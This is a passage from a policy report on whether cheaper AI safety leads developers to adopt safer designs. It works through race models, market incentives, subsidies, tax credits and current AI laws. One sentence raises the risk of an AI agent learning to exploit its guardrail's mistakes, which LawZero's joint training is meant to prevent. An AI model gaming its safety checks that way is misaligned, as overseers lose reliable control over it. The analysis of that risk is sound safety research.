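| New predictor with a guardrail | From scratch | Yes, if its assumptions hold | Forecasts, research and checking agents |
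| Agent built on the new predictor | From scratch, at a scale similar to leading models | No | Replacing ordinary agents |

The agent competes most directly with what companies sell now, but LawZero has not yet published a safety argument for it. Bengio says he can extend the same mathematics to agents, partly by training the agent and its guardrail together in one network, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. He expects this to take longer than the guardrail, perhaps years rather than months.

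## Whether developers adopt safer designs once they are cheaper

A developer that learns to make AI safe more cheaply can use the saving to improve safety further, lower prices or make its systems more capable. If the company with the most capable system wins most of the market, the developer has a strong reason to choose capability, and cheaper safety may do little to prevent a disaster.

### What developers in a race do with cheaper computing

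Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If a developer spends X_p units on performance and X_s on safety, it achieves

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so an s of 19 means a 95% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how much extra computing power helps. The exponent θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a high θ means a large alignment tax.

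A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize of 1, but only if nobody causes a disaster. If anyone does, each developer loses d. With σ for the chance that nobody causes a disaster and r for the price of computing power, each developer tries to maximise

σ · q − (1 − σ) · d − r · (X_s + X_p)

Jensen and colleagues found that when developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ), which is then less than 1. Developers could compensate by spending a larger share on safety, but in a race they don't increase that share enough.

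The table shows the solutions to these equations for two identical developers. Both α and β are ½, θ is 2, and each developer would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning. Each starts with a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster. The paper's analysis changed only the price of all computing power. The last row extends it to a subsidy for safety alone.

| Price of computing power | Used for safety | Used for performance | Chance of a disaster |
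|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 100 | 100 | 9.8% |
| Half price for everything | 219 | 165 | 10.8% |
| Half price for safety only | 180 | 118 | 8.7% |

When the price of all computing power halves, developers more than double the amount they use for safety, but the risk still rises because the extra performance makes safety so much harder. If θ were ½ instead of 2, the same price cut would reduce the risk to 8.8%.

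The subsidy for safety alone reduces the risk, but developers respond to it by using 18% more computing power for performance. If they had added the same extra safety without this increase, the risk would have fallen to 7.4%. The race therefore cancels more than half of the possible reduction in risk.

Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, and it probably differs between designs. If LawZero is right that accuracy and safety do not conflict in its predictor, θ is zero or negative for Scientist AI, and cheaper computing would make that design safer. A new design could therefore change how developers respond to lower costs, as well as lowering the costs.

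### Subsidising one developer

In the same model, a government can make a disaster as unlikely as it wants by giving one developer a large enough subsidy. Rivals then have almost no chance of winning, so the developer no longer needs to concentrate on performance and can afford a great deal of safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk, because it makes performance cheaper without ending the race.

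This result depends on the prize having a fixed value. A developer that wanted more advanced AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance after its rivals had given up. The policy would also leave one company dominant, which a government might not want for other reasons.

Helping the weaker developer catch up can make the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues considered two developers, one twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and a subsidy that halved the price of computing. When safety and performance conflicted moderately, subsidising only the stronger developer was safest. Subsidising the weaker one narrowed the gap between them, which gave both more reason to cut corners on safety. When the conflict was very strong, having no subsidy was safest.

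Subsidising the more cautious developer isn't always best either, because its less cautious rival may cut corners to keep up, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for that. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising the cautious developer was reliably better only when its rival greatly overestimated how easy safety was and no one but the winner could cause a disaster. They checked all these claims by solving the model for many parameter values, but did not prove them in general.

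Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that giving every company more resources can make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on the number of companies. In their model, the extra resources always bring artificial general intelligence sooner. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because each can then pursue both speed and safety.

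LawZero may be closer to the publicly supported project that Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors considered, which puts safety before speed and leads private competitors to be more cautious too. It does not fit Jensen's model well, because the model leaves out developers that care only about safety, and because LawZero's government funding is far too small to make large companies give up.

### When a small disadvantage still loses the race

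If the winner takes everything, reducing the alignment tax almost to zero may not be enough. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who either take precautions or skip them and work s times as fast. A developer that skips precautions risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

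When the prize is large, developers in this model tend to skip precautions if the risk is below 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of development without precautions divided by the speed with them. But they would be better off as a group if everyone took precautions whenever the risk is above 1 − 1/s. Developers therefore tend to make the wrong choice for the group when the risk is between these two thresholds. That range is 33% to 78% if skipping precautions makes development 50% faster, and 1% to 67% if it makes development only 1% faster.

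The range widens because a 1% lead still wins the whole prize, while precautions have become so cheap that skipping them is almost never worthwhile for the group. The assumption that such a small lead wins everything is extreme. It fits a race in which the first system gives its owner a decisive advantage much better than it fits a market where several companies share the customers.

Han and colleagues also compared rewards with punishments. Rewarding careful developers with help that speeds up their work can make safe choices more common without slowing progress. Punishing careless developers can also work, but it may hold back development that was worth the risk.

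Faster progress in safety research doesn't necessarily stop AI companies from racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can pause, race at full speed or do anything in between, while the level of capability that society can handle safely rises steadily. Even if that level rises almost as fast as the companies can develop AI, both may race at full speed because each expects the other to. They can also pause together if they haven't gone too far beyond the safe level.

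A required safety budget would help, but perhaps less than its size suggests. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) models three developers racing through the period in which AI takes over AI research. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race with 5% of their computing power devoted to safety. Requiring all three to devote 25% to safety lowers this to 54%. A common limit on the share they use for capability research lowers it to 4%, but the period then lasts 69 months instead of 18.

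The larger budget achieves so little partly because Gan assumes that half of what developers learn about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and that the rest grows with the square root of the safety share. Multiplying the share by five therefore speeds up learning by only 62%. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages.

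### Customers who pay for safety

Business customers lose money when an AI system misbehaves, which can give developers a reason to spend more on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot offers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency harmed by such mistakes will pay more for a safer model, or train the model further with its own data.

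In Tsoy's model, one provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each customer. The customers can add training of their own before they compete for sales. A customer's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b sets the cost of accidents caused by imperfect training. The exponent β, which is separate from the one in the race model, sets how quickly more data reduces accidents.

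If β is 1 and customers do some of the training themselves, halving the price of safety data raises the effective amount of data by 41% and lowers the cost of accidents by 29%. Customers also spend less on safety in total, but they don't use the saving in a way that makes accidents more likely.

The two models reach different conclusions mainly because of four assumptions.

| | Jensen and colleagues | Tsoy |
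|---|---|---|
| Conflict between safety and usefulness | Can be large | Extra safety training never reduces usefulness |
| Who pays for an accident | Every developer | The customer using the system |
| What competitors can win | A single prize | Ordinary sales |
| Type of harm | A disaster | Frequent, smaller errors |

In Tsoy's model, competition generally makes customer companies spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals.

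The provider may still spend too little. Suppose an improvement costs $10 million and is worth $1.5 million to each of ten customers. If the provider can recover only half of that $15 million total through higher fees, it would lose $2.5 million, so it doesn't make the improvement. The customers would gain if they paid for it together, but each negotiates separately. A subsidy of slightly more than $2.5 million would make the improvement profitable for the provider.

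Subsidizing customers' own safety training may lead the provider to do less, because customers can now do it more cheaply. In the theoretical model, the total safety training for these customers doesn't fall, but anyone who used the provider's AI model directly would have less protection.

Tsoy's results probably apply well to toxic answers and bad advice, which customers notice. He excludes catastrophic risks, which customers have little reason to pay to prevent.

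Carmakers have had mixed results from offering safety features voluntarily. In *Catalytic Regulation*, law professor Arbel (2026) describes how Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, nine years before American law required belts in new cars, and built a successful brand around safety. But seat belts protect the buyer. An AI safeguard that protects strangers is more like a catalytic converter, which few drivers would have bought voluntarily.

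### Why companies underfund safety research

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI companies do too little research into new safety methods because the costs are high, fixed and due upfront, while much of the benefit goes to competitors. Competition for market share makes this worse. So does the industry's shared reputation, since one company's disaster could damage all of them, much as the Three Mile Island accident damaged the nuclear power industry.

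Trout proposes a law requiring a few major developers to carry insurance against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they jointly own. Such an insurer would have a reason to fund research that no single developer would fund, because it would save on claims from every developer it covered.

This works only if the insurer can estimate how much the research reduces the risk, which is hard for a catastrophe that has never happened. Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. Trout thinks a well-designed requirement could overcome this, though he works for a company that underwrites AI risks.

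### What each instrument pays for

Governments can reduce the alignment tax in several ways, but each lowers a different part of it. Developers can also obtain much of the government funding meant for safety by relabelling ordinary product work as safety work.

| Instrument | Part of the alignment tax it lowers | How a developer could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Discovering a method | Apply for money to do product research it had already planned |
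| Compute credit | Experiments and extra training | Run existing safety work on the free chips and move its own chips to capability research |
| Tax credit for research | Discovery and testing | Reclassify routine security and reliability work |
| Tax credit for buyers | Higher running costs | Get an existing product certified without making it safer |
| Purchase commitment | Early development and running costs, by guaranteeing revenue | Lobby for a specification that its existing product meets |
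| Mandate | None directly, but competitors have to pay too | Present existing checks as compliance |

Grants suit a design that nobody yet knows how to build. Governments can also give them to universities and non-profits, which have fewer products to which they could secretly divert the money. But a grant pays for research whether or not anyone uses the result, and the history of scrubbers suggests that research without future customers may produce few usable inventions.

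Compute credits help a group such as LawZero that has ideas but few chips. A large developer can easily misuse them by moving computing power between tasks. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) notes that Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". If a developer already uses 100 units for safety and receives 50 more, it can move half of its existing safety work to the new units and use the 50 it has freed for capabilities, and an inspector who checked only the subsidised chips would see only safety work.

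With relabelling, the subsidy would work like a price cut for all computing power, which raised the risk of disaster in the race example from 9.8% to 10.8%. Besides wasting public money, relabelling can therefore turn a subsidy that reduces this risk into one that increases it.

Developers may also fail to keep their promises about safety. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Arbel writes that the team ended up with 1–2%, and OpenAI disbanded it within a year.

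With a tax credit, companies choose the research and the government pays part of the cost. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel propose a credit for AI safety research, incentives for people who buy secure AI products, and a rule that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers to fund public research. They model the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed what they spent it on.

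Eyal-Cohen and Arbel see an advantage in a credit that can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. This makes the policy easier to pass but leaves the reward for winning the race unchanged. An earlier draft, Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, also included escalating tax penalties, which would have made unsafe systems less profitable. Taking back a credit is a weaker deterrent because a developer can lose only what it received. An ordinary tax credit is also worth nothing to a non-profit that pays no income tax.

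A tax credit for buyers directly lowers what they pay. Arbel suggests a credit of perhaps 10% on the use of certified systems. That would cover an alignment tax of up to about 11%, which is more than the about 1% that Anthropic's latest filter adds but less than the 23.7% that the first version added. A design that cost four times as much as its rival would still cost 3.6 times as much after the credit.

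A purchase commitment guarantees customers for a product that does not exist yet. The developer gets paid only if it delivers the product, so it earns nothing by relabelling other research as safety work. The difficulty is specifying the product. A government could fairly easily promise to buy well-calibrated forecasts from a system that cannot act by itself, but it would struggle to define a system that will never deceive anyone.

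Mandates immediately make rivals bear the same extra cost, and may later reduce that cost by stimulating innovation. They address the race more directly than a subsidy does, provided they cover the main competitors and meet the other conditions that made the car standards work. A tax on harm could do the same. But Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that governments have to design each tax for a specific harm, and warn of measurement problems and of activity moving elsewhere.

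### Telling safety work from product work

The same project can often serve both safety and commercial purposes. Testing whether an agent ignores its instructions might prevent a disaster, but it also makes the agent easier to sell. So it is difficult to design a subsidy that pays only for work the company would not have done otherwise.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit for companies that spend more than in the previous year, publish their findings and maintain a public policy for managing risks. Axios (2025) reported that the group would press Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget legislation.

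The requirement to spend more is useful, but its effect depends on what the company counts as safety spending. Suppose a company spends $100 million on safety and relabels another $20 million of routine testing as safety work. If a 25 percent credit covers all qualifying spending, the company can claim $30 million without doing anything new. If the credit covers only the increase, the company can claim $5 million, and it must increase spending again to claim the next year.

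The list of qualifying research is also broad. Its eight areas include data privacy and human-AI collaboration, where companies already have commercial reasons to work. Eyal and Arbel similarly wanted to start with broad categories and refine them later. According to a review by the tax scholar Doron Narotzki, their categories included staff training and tests against attacks. They argued that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. Still, a narrower list, limited for example to methods for detecting deception or to the training of non-agentic systems, would leave companies less work to relabel as safety research.

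Arbel thinks the problem is manageable because companies already spend as much as they want on capabilities. He argues that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational, especially given the risk to the company's reputation. But relabelling doesn't require an elaborate scheme, because a company can rationally claim the subsidy for work it was going to do anyway.

Paying for results avoids some of this, but Arbel himself points out that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so a developer could earn a safety reward just by training a larger model. The reward should depend on how much safer a system is than an equally capable one, and someone other than the developer should run the comparison.

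### What current AI laws reward

Most AI laws in force or soon to take effect require companies to document risks and take minimum precautions, but they give developers little reason to choose a fundamentally safer design.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. Developers can be fined for breaking their own plans but get no reward for exceeding them, which may encourage them to promise less.

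According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, New York's RAISE bill mainly required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan for their most powerful models and put "appropriate" safeguards in place. The safeguard requirement goes beyond paperwork, but it sets a minimum rather than rewarding improvement. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that an amended version takes effect in January 2027.

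The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce serious risks as well as assess them. It also requires human oversight for high-risk uses such as hiring, though The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules will now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

California and the EU decide which general-purpose models to cover largely by how much computing power went into training them. A full-scale Scientist AI would therefore face much the same duties as an agent of the same size, even if it were much safer.

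An exemption in the EU's high-risk AI rules comes closest to rewarding a less agentic design. A system that only prepares information for a person's decision, or improves work a person has finished, can avoid most of the duties if it poses no significant risk and does not profile people. This gives developers some reason to leave decisions to people. But the exemption depends on how a company uses the system, so an agent restricted to preparatory work could qualify too.

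Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. The audits could reduce risk if they lead to better precautions. But in his model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from moving faster.
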